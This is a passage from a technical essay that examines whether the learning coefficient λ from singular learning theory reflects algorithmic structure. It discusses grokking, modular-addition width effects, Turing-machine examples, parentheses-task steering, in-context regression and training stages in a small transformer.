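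*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) presents a different theory, which describes grokking as a phase transition without using λ. The theory predicts when a network starts to learn useful features, both for modular addition and for a cubic polynomial. After grokking, the network is in a state similar to a mixed phase, like ice floating in water. According to Cullen and colleagues, the number of examples, the noise and the width control the transition in this theory.

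A mixed phase, in which some neurons specialize in the task while others stay close to random, could help explain the effect of width on λ. Each near-random neuron can still raise λ by as much as 26.5, so λ would rise with width even if the specialized neurons were the same in every network. Nobody seems to have counted the two groups of neurons in networks of different widths and compared the counts with λ.

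### Why the two studies disagree about width

Panickssery and Vaintrob found almost the opposite effect of width in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition* (2023), where λ rose only slightly when the number of parameters more than tripled. Both studies found that λ rises linearly with p, so their results conflict only on width.

The activation function could account for much of the difference. A ReLU neuron can be dead, meaning it outputs zero for every input. Its weights then don't matter, and it adds nothing to λ. A squared neuron outputs zero for every input pair only if its two input weights cancel each time. One reader of the 2023 post asked how many of the unconstrained directions came from neurons that were dead or nearly dead. If most of the extra neurons in the larger networks were dead, that would explain why λ hardly rose.

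The loss functions also differ. Squared error penalizes any deviation from the target output, so even a small stray contribution from a spare neuron raises the loss. The 2023 networks used cross-entropy, which mainly rewards a wide margin between the score of the right answer and the others. When the margin is wide, small errors in the scores barely change the loss, so the spare weights may be able to vary almost freely within the sampler's tolerance.

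Regularization could weaken or strengthen λ's dependence on width. Strong weight decay removes neurons that the network doesn't need, which would weaken it. But Panickssery and Vaintrob also predicted that strong regularization would make λ rise with the number of circuits, so λ would rise with width if wider networks keep more circuits. The 2026 networks were trained with light weight decay, which may have left most of their neurons active.

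Other differences make it harder to identify the cause. The 2023 networks trained on 80 percent of the pairs instead of 40, for fewer steps and at a much higher learning rate. They also converted each number into a learned representation before the hidden layer. The two studies used different sampler settings, and settings that are insensitive to gentle curvature could make the estimated λ look flat or steep as width increases, depending on how curvature changes with width.

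Researchers could settle this by training networks of several widths on the same pairs, with every combination of activation function (squared or ReLU), loss (squared error or cross-entropy) and weight decay (several strengths). They would estimate λ for all the networks with the same sampler settings, then repeat the estimates with a second set of settings. For each network, they would count the active neurons, the frequencies and, where the activation is squared, the distinct atoms. If λ follows the number of active neurons in all the networks, the two studies don't conflict. If λ rises with width when all three counts stay the same, the rise comes from spare neurons or the sampler.

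Two checks that need less compute would separate those last possibilities. The first is to add silent neurons to a trained narrow network, which leaves its function and circuits unchanged, and measure how much the estimate rises. The second is to calculate, without the sampler, how many independent ways the weights can change the training outputs. This is feasible for small p and moderate widths, and half the resulting number is a lower bound on exact λ at a perfect solution. Repeating the calculation for networks trained on a random table would show whether networks that learn addition have fewer constrained directions than networks of the same size that only memorize.

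## Two algorithms for the same task

The modular-addition studies compare networks that have different numbers of similar circuits, or networks before and after they learn the rule. To test whether λ distinguishes kinds of mechanism, we need to compare two different algorithms that solve the same task equally well.

Such a test could support the claim that different algorithms for the same task can have different λ. It could also support the stronger claim that λ identifies the algorithm, so that someone who knew only λ could tell which one a network uses. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because two different algorithms can also have the same λ, even in a model with only two parameters.

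### Machines that misread their instructions

The model is a reduced version of a construction in *Programs as Singularities*, where Murfet and Troiani (2025) study Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A machine is always in one of a few states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of instructions gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move.

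A table is discrete, so it has no neighborhood whose volume we could measure. Murfet and Troiani therefore replace each entry in the table with a set of probabilities over the possible values, and the machine draws a new value every time it reads the entry. With 2 symbols and 3 states, this gives a 30-dimensional space. An ordinary machine is a corner of that space, where each entry has one value with probability 1. They also replace the loss with H, the squared probability of a wrong answer averaged over the inputs, and prove that H has the same λ as the loss.

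One of their examples is a machine that accepts any string of A's and B's containing at least one A. It starts with the answer "no", reads from left to right, and switches permanently to "yes" when it meets an A. Suppose it can misread only two instructions. With probability v it fails to switch on an A, and with probability u it switches on a B. A second machine looks only at the first letter and answers "yes" if it is an A. It misreads an A with probability v and a B with probability u.

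The two machines give different answers to BA. When u and v are zero, both machines are always right if the only inputs are AA and BB, or if the only inputs are AB and BB. The table compares the machines when the two inputs are equally common.

| Inputs | Machine | Chance of a wrong answer | λ | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA, BB | Any A | v² on AA, about 2u on BB | 3/4 | 4 |
| AA, BB | First letter | v on AA, u on BB | 1 | 2 |
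| AB, BB | Any A | about v on AB, about 2u on BB | 1 | 5 |
| AB, BB | First letter | v on AB, u on BB | 1 | 2 |

On AA, the any-A machine is wrong only if it misses both A's, so its H contains v⁴ where the first-letter machine's contains v². By the sum rule, its λ is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, compared with 1 for the first-letter machine. A Bayesian learner with enough data would therefore prefer the any-A machine, although both always answer correctly. On AB, there is no second A to make up for missing the first, so both machines have λ = 1 and λ does not distinguish them.

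Murfet and Troiani prove a general version of the first result. If a machine corrects errors as it runs, many low-order terms of H vanish, which puts an upper bound on its λ. A low λ here indicates that the program tolerates errors, but such a program need not be short.

Other differences between machines appear only in finer geometric data, such as the Hessian of H. For each table entry and each input, Murfet and Troiani count the single misreadings of that entry that would make the answer wrong. Half the second derivative of H with respect to two entries is the product of their counts, averaged over inputs. If a machine handles two groups of inputs by separate routes, an entry used only on one route and an entry used only on the other never matter for the same input, so the second derivative for that pair is zero.

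A difference in how two machines' parts are arranged need not show in λ, even when it shows in the full Hessian. Suppose that in the first machine entry 1 matters for half the inputs and entry 2 for the other half, so that H = (w₁² + w₂²)/2, where w₁ and w₂ are their error probabilities. In the second machine both entries matter for every input, and H is about (w₁ + w₂)². The mixed second derivative of H is 0 for the first machine and 2 for the second, so their Hessians differ. Probabilities can't be negative, so keeping H below ε forces both w₁ and w₂ below roughly √ε in either machine, and λ = 1 for both. If negative values were possible, the errors in the second machine could cancel and its λ would be 1/2.

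Murfet and Troiani describe λ as a starting point and do not claim that it captures all of a program's structure. They expect the smaller terms of the free energy to matter in choosing between programs. They also note that "internal structure" has no general formal definition for programs, so the evidence that geometry reflects it has to come from examples.

### Nested or equal-count parentheses

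A similar choice arises in trained networks. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to say whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The string (()) is nested, and the string ))(( is not, even though it also has two opening and two closing parentheses. They left strings like the second one out of the training data, so every training example was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses.

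A network can fit these data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the numbers are equal. Its accuracy on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned. Accuracy is near 1 if the network checks nesting, because it rejects those strings, and near 0 if it only counts, because it accepts them. Li and colleagues found that separately trained networks mostly fell into one group or the other.

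In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control which rule a network learns by changing the λ of each solution. When two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner favors the one with lower λ, so data that raise the λ of one rule should steer networks toward the other.

To find such data, they took 30 of Li and colleagues' networks and 1,024 training strings. For each network and string, they estimated a susceptibility, which is how much the network's λ would change if the string became more common. They then compared the three networks that scored highest on the omitted strings (about 0.91) with the three that scored lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0.000), and looked for strings that affected the two groups differently.

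They selected two types of string. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Based on the estimates, they expected these strings to raise the λ of the nesting rule. "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for at least as much of the string as opening ones outnumber closing ones. They expected these to raise the λ of the counting rule.

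Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new strings of each type and substituted them for some of the incorrectly formed strings in the 200,000-string training set. Almost nested strings made up about 18 percent of the first modified set, compared with about 0.5 percent of random strings. The researchers measured λ on both new sets in 15 of the existing networks, then trained 100 new networks on each set and on the original, combining 10 random starting points with 10 orderings of the data.

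| Training data | λ of nesting networks | λ of counting networks | Mean accuracy of new networks on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | rises substantially | hardly changes | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | falls most | falls less | 0.497 |

When the data had more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. When it had more almost equal strings, a larger share learned the nesting rule than on the original data, but many still did not.

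The first intervention worked as planned. The second was supposed to raise λ for the counting rule, but it lowered λ for both rules, and by more for the nesting rule. The difference between the two λ values still changed in the intended direction, and the networks' behavior also shifted as intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that the prediction failed because it assumes tiny changes to the data, while their changes were large.

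This is good evidence that estimates of λ respond differently in networks that use different algorithms. The response to almost nested strings separated the two groups even though both had nearly perfect training accuracy. But the change in λ between two datasets separated them, which amounts to comparing data-refined LLCs. Choosing the strings also required networks already known to use each rule. Wang and Murfet used six, and five of them were among the 15 in which they then measured λ, so the measurement was not a fully independent check.

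Exact λ can't explain the changes if the networks have the lowest possible loss on every string. Moving the weights then can't lower the loss on any string, so making some strings fifty times more common multiplies the total excess loss by at most fifty. As long as no type of string is added or removed, the excess loss changes only by bounded factors, which leave λ unchanged. Almost nested strings were already possible in the original data, though rare.

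So the estimates probably changed because the loss became steeper or gentler, as can happen in the quadratic networks. With the sampler settings used here (nβ = 100 and a spring stiffness of 500), a direction with second derivative 1 adds 0.08 to the estimate, and one with second derivative 10 adds 0.33. This argument is an idealization because the trained networks are not perfect, but it makes the Hessian trace an obvious comparison. If the trace had selected the same strings, the experiment would support steering by curvature in general, with no special role for λ.

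A Bayesian learner with limited data is also sensitive to steepness, so the free-energy explanation could still be right, but it would depend on the volume at a particular tolerance instead of the limiting exponent. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues more generally that the large-sample approximation can be very inaccurate for high-dimensional networks with finite data.

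The retraining result may also have a simpler explanation. In an almost nested string, the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones only at the last two positions. A partly trained nesting check could easily miss this, but the final count is off by two, as in many other strings. Extra examples of this type would therefore penalize networks that were starting to learn the nesting rule, whatever that rule's λ. Wang and Murfet's results fit their account but don't rule this one out.

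### A general solution that gives way to a specialized one

In the parentheses task, both rules have the same training loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies two algorithms whose losses differ slightly, and estimates λ for networks that approximate each of them.

Each training sequence contains 16 examples of one linear rule. An input x is a list of eight numbers, and the output y is t·x plus noise, where t is a list of eight hidden coefficients called the task. The network has to predict each y from the examples earlier in the sequence. The tasks come from a fixed set of size M, and the experimenters vary M.

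One algorithm, ridge regression, estimates t from the examples by least squares with a slight pull toward zero. It works for any task, including new ones. The specialized alternative memorizes the M tasks and averages them, giving more weight to tasks that better fit the examples so far. In this experiment, a task's weight is proportional to exp(−4S), where S is the sum of its squared errors. If one task's S is 1 higher than another's, its weight is about 55 times smaller.

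On the training data, the specialized method has the lowest possible loss for any finite M, but as M grows, its advantage over ridge shrinks and it has to store more. With one task, the network only has to multiply the input by eight fixed numbers and can ignore the examples. With 100 tasks, it has to store all of them and compare each with the examples.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on M tasks, for values of M from 1 to 32,768, and also on an unlimited supply of tasks. The finished networks behaved like the specialized method up to M = 128, like ridge from M = 362 upward, and in between at 182 and 256. During training, the networks with M from 16 to 128 first approached ridge, the general solution, and then moved toward the specialized one, so their error on new tasks fell and later rose.

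Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and λ in the free-energy formula. Their explanation requires the specialized solution's λ to rise with M and to exceed ridge's λ at about the value of M where the networks start to visit ridge on the way to the specialized solution.

The estimates mostly agree. For networks that ended up specialized, λ started below the value for ridge, rose with M, and crossed that value around where the temporary ridge stage first appeared. For large M, λ settled at the value for ridge. But the specialized networks' λ stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which Carroll and colleagues hadn't expected. They suggest that these networks may only partly implement the specialized method.

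The crossing supports the claim that different algorithms can have different λ, but it also shows why λ can't identify them. A specialized network's λ is below that of ridge at small M and above it at larger M, so near the crossing, two networks with almost the same λ use different methods. The plateau is also a problem, because λ hardly changes between M = 32 and M = 128 even though the number of tasks quadruples. Carroll and colleagues identified the algorithms without using λ, by comparing the networks' predictions with those of the two ideal methods.

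The support for the free-energy explanation is also indirect. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ only after training, and used the value from the network trained on unlimited tasks as the λ of ridge at every M. The formula compares two solutions on the same data, so it requires the λ of ridge on M tasks, which could be different. The theory also predicts that ridge eventually gives way to the specialized solution at every finite M, but above the threshold the networks never left ridge. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training and a difference between training and Bayesian learning as possible reasons, but leave the question open.

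### The encoding objection

Carroll and colleagues could assign a λ only to a network that carries out ridge regression, not to ridge regression itself, because λ depends on the architecture. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, had centered an objection on this point in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He argues that λ reflects how a model encodes a function and has no necessary connection to how simple the function is. In a reply to a comment, he calls it a type error to describe a function as having a low λ.

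Skalse criticizes the argument that neural networks generalize because Bayesian learners favor solutions with low λ, these solutions correspond to simple functions, and simple functions generalize well. He accepts the first step as a theorem but says that the second needs an extra assumption about the architecture.

Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree 4 with 15 weights. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two other weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit the only data point, x = 1, y = 1. He says x⁴ has the lower λ because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged, so the learner is biased toward the more complicated function.

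This calculation is wrong. With one data point, the loss is (f(1) − 1)². Changing the constant term alone shifts f(1) at a constant rate, so exactly one direction is constrained near every solution, and λ = 1/2 for all of them. The example also fails with more data. If the inputs determine all five coefficients, each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ whether or not its correct value is zero, so every polynomial in the family has λ = 5/2. The multiplicity is 11 for f(x) = 1 and 7 for x⁴, which gives the simpler function a slight advantage.

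The conclusion is still right, because a different encoding produces the effect. The model f(x) = w³ + (1 + v³)x⁴, with two weights and the same data point, has loss (w³ + v³)². The function 1 corresponds to w = 1 and v = −1, where λ = 1/2. The function x⁴ corresponds to w = v = 0, where λ = 1/3. With enough data, a Bayesian learner favors x⁴. If we replace w³ and 1 + v³ with plain weights, the model can express the same functions, but both solutions have λ = 1/2.

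In the discussion under the post, Murfet accepted that such models exist. He distinguished λ from the length of the shortest description (Kolmogorov complexity, when the description is a program), as he did again in the interview with Filan. He thought the theory came close to explaining how models with too many weights can generalize at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet therefore conceded the point in dispute and narrowed what λ is supposed to explain.

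Another reply was that Kolmogorov complexity also depends on an encoding, since a program's length depends on the programming language. This is true, but changing the language provably changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed constant. Strings can be arbitrarily complex, so the constant is negligible for sufficiently complex ones. The same commenter offered only what he called a wild conjecture that something similar holds for λ. Skalse answered that the conjecture, as stated, would hold trivially, because λ has a maximum and a minimum within each model. A measure of complexity can therefore depend on an encoding and still be useful, but λ lacks a theorem like the one that makes this dependence tolerable for Kolmogorov complexity.

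The most useful reply concerns actual networks. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces joined at corners. If two neighboring pieces line up, the corner between them disappears, and the weights that set its position can vary without changing the function. A function with fewer corners therefore leaves more freedom in the weights. This is a reason to expect simpler functions to have lower λ in such networks, much as spare units add less to λ than necessary ones do. Skalse agreed that λ and simplicity are almost certainly correlated in neural networks, but argued that the correlation comes from the architecture and has to be shown separately.

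Skalse's own explanation of generalization is that random weights are far more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones, and that training resembles random sampling among the weights that fit the data. Foré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, replied that this is also a theory of learning in singular models, so it could count as part of singular learning theory. That classification may be right, but it doesn't connect λ to simplicity.

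The objection weakens the structural reading less than it weakens the explanation of generalization. If λ depended only on the function, it could not distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function. The any-A and first-letter machines differ in λ on AA and BB because λ depends on how each one reaches its answers. But the same sensitivity lets λ change with details of the encoding unrelated to the algorithm, such as the cubes in the polynomial example. A difference in λ between two networks is therefore evidence about their algorithms only if they share an architecture. To separate the two influences, one could train nesting and counting networks in several architectures and check whether the same rule has the higher λ in all of them.

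## Stages of training in a small language model

In the parentheses and regression tasks, the experimenters knew before training which algorithms a network might learn. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text, but earlier researchers had identified a few mechanisms that very small language models learn and devised a test for each. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated λ throughout the training of one such model and compared the rises and falls in λ with the results of those tests.

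The model is a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each, no other processing layers, and about 3.4 million weights. It reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 5,000) and predicts the next token. Training took 50,000 steps and used about 5 billion tokens.

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of estimated λ and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They placed a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero or briefly came close to it, which gave them five stages. They chose these points by analogy with a Bayesian learner, which stays near one solution for a while before shifting to the next, so that λ levels off between shifts.

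| Stage | Steps | Main development | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Bigrams | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Longer common sequences | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | None found | −0.34 | +1.77 |

The boundaries on either side of LM3 are a peak and a trough, where the slope must pass through zero. The other two boundaries are points where a rise levels off, so identifying them depends on how close to zero the researchers required the slope to be.

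### What the network learns in each stage

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. A network that uses only bigram statistics predicts the next token from how often each token follows the current one in the training data. Hoogland and colleagues compared the language model's predictions with those frequencies. The match was closest around the end of LM1, when the score was only 0.3 above its lowest possible value.

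In LM2 the network learns longer sequences, including multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent, such as "neither … nor". To predict most of these, the network needs the order of the tokens, which it gets from its positional embedding, a list of numbers for each position in the text. Setting the embedding to zero barely affected the network's predictions before step 900, but made them increasingly worse afterward. During LM2, the network also became much better at completing common three- and four-token sequences than at predicting tokens at the same positions in ordinary text.

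During stages LM3 and LM4, the model develops the two parts of an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose the name "Dursley" consists of the tokens D, urs and ley. A previous-token head in the first layer attends to the token just before the current one, so the network's representation of "ley" includes the fact that "urs" preceded it. When "urs" appears again, an induction head in the second layer attends to the earlier "ley" because it followed "urs", and raises the probability that "ley" comes next. The circuit works even for a name that never occurred in training.

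Hoogland and colleagues tested for both kinds of head with random sequences of tokens, where memorized phrases are no help. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token during LM3 and LM4. In LM4, two second-layer heads began to attend to earlier occurrences of a repeated token. Over the same period, the network's loss on the 500th token of a text fell relative to its loss on the 50th, as expected if the network uses earlier tokens to predict later ones.

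The connections between these heads began to form much earlier. Near the start of LM2, the weights of the future induction heads were already set up to read the output of first-layer heads, though the induction circuit had no measurable effect on predictions yet. This change in arrangement happened while the network was also memorizing multigrams. The 22.5 rise in λ during LM2 includes both changes, so we can't tell from it how much the new connections contributed, if anything.

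### A new mechanism and a lower λ

Previous-token heads began to form in LM3 while λ for the whole network fell, so a new mechanism doesn't have to raise λ. Under the sum rule, a mechanism should raise λ if it uses its own weights and everything else stays the same. But λ is a net total, so it would fall by 1.6 if a mechanism added 5 while changes elsewhere removed 6.6.

Hoogland and colleagues used nβ = 21.7, so dividing the estimate by 21.7 gives the average gap in loss between the original network and the sampler's disturbed versions of it. In LM3, this gap shrank by about 0.07 and the network's own loss fell by 0.18, so the disturbed networks improved by about 0.25 on average. In LM4, the network's loss fell by 0.40 but the gap grew by 0.40, so the disturbed networks were on average no better at the end of the stage than at the start.

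The fall is about 3 percent of the preceding rise, and the sampler could have caused it. The network was still learning, so the sampler may have drifted toward settings with lower loss, as it sometimes did in the toy model of superposition. A drop of 0.07 in the average loss would account for the whole fall. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates were stable when the spring holding the sampler in place was stiff enough, but they acknowledge that no theory explains why the method works away from a minimum.

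Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same network with slightly different sampler settings and many kinds of text. On children's stories, program code and several human languages, the curve mostly flattened in LM3 instead of falling. On scientific abstracts, the fall was larger and continued into LM4. They thought the settings were more likely than the texts to have moved the boundaries.

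The estimated λ also falls in a one-layer network, which has no second layer where an induction head could use the output of a previous-token head. Hoogland and colleagues found that it dropped between steps 400 and 900, and that the network's predictions matched the bigram frequencies best at step 900, the same step as the two-layer network's. So the same skill matured while λ was falling in the one-layer network and rising in the two-layer network. The researchers did not investigate the cause, and they used different sampler settings for the two networks, but a fall evidently doesn't require an induction circuit.

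### The case for simplification

Hoogland and colleagues interpret a fall in λ as a simplification of the network's computation. Wang and colleagues argue that when λ falls, it takes fewer bits to specify a neighborhood of good weights, so the weights contain less information, and the network may have discarded details of its training data. They compare this to the brain's pruning of synapses during development, but avoid the word "forgetting" because its meaning here is unclear.

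λ measures how many additional bits a network needs for each further halving of its excess loss, not the total information it stores. Treating those bits as stored information is therefore less justified than it sounds, because λ could fall while the network stores just as much as before.

The best evidence for simplification comes from a second model in the paper by Hoogland and colleagues. This transformer has about 52,000 weights and learns in-context linear regression from an unlimited supply of tasks. Carroll and colleagues later used the same kind of problem. The model learned to guess zero in the first stage and to use the examples in the second, and λ rose by 21.4 and then 149. In the next two stages, λ fell by 12.3 and then 44.1 while the loss improved slightly.

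During those falls, many weights in the network's normalization layers, which rescale signals between processing steps, shrank to nearly zero, although the training procedure didn't penalize large weights. The network came to read its answer from a few of its 64 internal dimensions and became worse at handling unusually large inputs. These changes are evidence, independent of λ, that the network became simpler.

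Even here, the link to λ is incomplete. A normalization weight and the output weight that follows it affect the answer only through their product, like the weights in the two-weight network with output abx, so the pair adds 1/2 to exact λ even when both are zero. Any fall in exact λ would have to come from earlier weights that no longer affect the answer because they feed the ignored dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the shrinking weights explain part of the fall, but note that their argument strictly requires the weights to reach zero.

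Nobody has found a comparable collapse in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible for the fall in this stage. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied their paper, says the fall "remains mysterious".

The free-energy formula doesn't explain the timing of these falls either. In LM3 and in both falling stages of the regression model, the loss and λ fell together, so the later solution is better on both terms. As with grokking, the formula gives no reason for a Bayesian learner with enough data to visit the earlier solution first. Hoogland and colleagues make a similar point about solutions with equal loss, and consider a full explanation of falling λ an open problem.

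### Can both rises and falls be signs of structure?

The accompanying post loosely associates a rise in λ with the formation of new structure, and a fall with compression into a simpler algorithm. Both ideas are reasonable, and a network may well do both as it develops. But if a rise counts as evidence of new structure and a fall as evidence of compression, neither a rise nor a fall in λ can count against the theory.

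Cases in which λ and structure change separately don't refute the general rule either. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant development in LM5, although λ rose a little, but they acknowledge that their tests may have missed something. They also expect only large changes to appear in the λ curve, so a mechanism that forms without affecting the curve would not be a counterexample. These cautions are sensible in an exploratory study, but together they mean that almost no result could count against the rule.

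The rule becomes testable if the researcher has to state in advance what a fall in λ will involve. If the network discards memorized sequences during LM3, some sequences that it could complete at step 6,500 should be harder for it to complete by step 8,500. This decline should also be larger in training runs where λ falls further. If there is no such decline, the claim that the network discards memorized sequences during LM3 is wrong, even if λ fell for another reason that could be called simplification.

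In the regression model, the embedding that carries the inputs into the network began to lose a dimension in the second half of the second stage, while λ was still rising. Compression can therefore begin well before λ falls. Hoogland and colleagues point out that λ rose more slowly from about the time the embedding began to lose a dimension, which fits the idea that compression was offsetting some of the growth.

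### Training runs without a fall

Wang and colleagues retrained the network three times, changing only the random seed. In some of the runs, λ for the whole network had no falling stage, but previous-token heads and induction heads still formed in every run. Of the four networks, including the original, two had two heads of each kind and two had one of each.

An induction circuit can therefore form without the fall in λ. This counts against treating the fall as a signature of previous-token heads, and it weakens LM3 as an example of a mechanism lowering λ. The fall may come from something else that often happens at about the same time. One candidate is the heads that store multigrams, since λ for those heads alone began to fall after LM2 in every run. Whether the total λ also falls could then depend on how much λ rises in the other heads.

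Published accounts differ on how often the fall occurs. In the final version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues report the first four stages, including LM3, in all five training runs. The disagreement is surprising because the two papers share several authors and the same basic design. The papers may have used different runs, or the sampler settings may have determined whether such a small dip was visible.

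The size of the estimates varies even more than their shape. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, plots the language model's estimates on an axis marked from 140 to 180. The final version plots five runs on an axis marked from 75 to 150. Half the number of weights is about 1.7 million, far larger than any of these values. At the settings used for the main run, a perfect sampler would count a direction with second derivative 1 as 0.09 instead of 0.5. Wang and colleagues trust the order of such estimates but not their values.

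### Dating an event or measuring structure

These experiments bear on two separate claims: that a change in λ's trajectory during training shows when something happened inside the network, and that the value of λ measures how much structure the network contains.

The first claim has fairly good support. The plateau at step 900 coincides with the best match to bigram frequencies and the first use of positional information, and researchers can find it without knowing about either. λ also shows boundaries that simpler measures miss. In the regression model, the Hessian trace and the largest second derivatives showed only one of the four boundaries, and for long periods they moved in the opposite direction to λ. In the language model, Wang and colleagues found that the trace missed the boundary between LM2 and LM3 and kept rising after LM4, when λ had nearly leveled off. So the estimate is not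 just a rescaled trace here, although that was a possible explanation of the results for quadratic networks.

The dates are still approximate. The accompanying post defines a boundary as a point where some structure or behavior has finished forming, but the previous-token heads were still strengthening after LM3 ended. Hoogland and colleagues also found the stages before they looked for developments, and with enough measures to choose from, some will change near any boundary. A stricter test would fix the smoothing, the tolerance and the list of measures first, then check in new runs whether the boundaries fall closer to the measured changes than randomly placed ones do.

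The results fit the second claim much less well. By step 6,500, before the induction circuit worked, λ had already made about 85 percent of its net rise over training. At that point the network had mostly learned which tokens tend to occur together. Stages LM3 and LM4, which produced the circuit, added only about 7 of the total rise of 58. λ was slightly lower at step 8,500, when previous-token heads were forming, than at step 6,500. The effective-dimension reading is consistent with these results, because a large collection of separate facts about tokens can constrain more weights than a general rule for copying.
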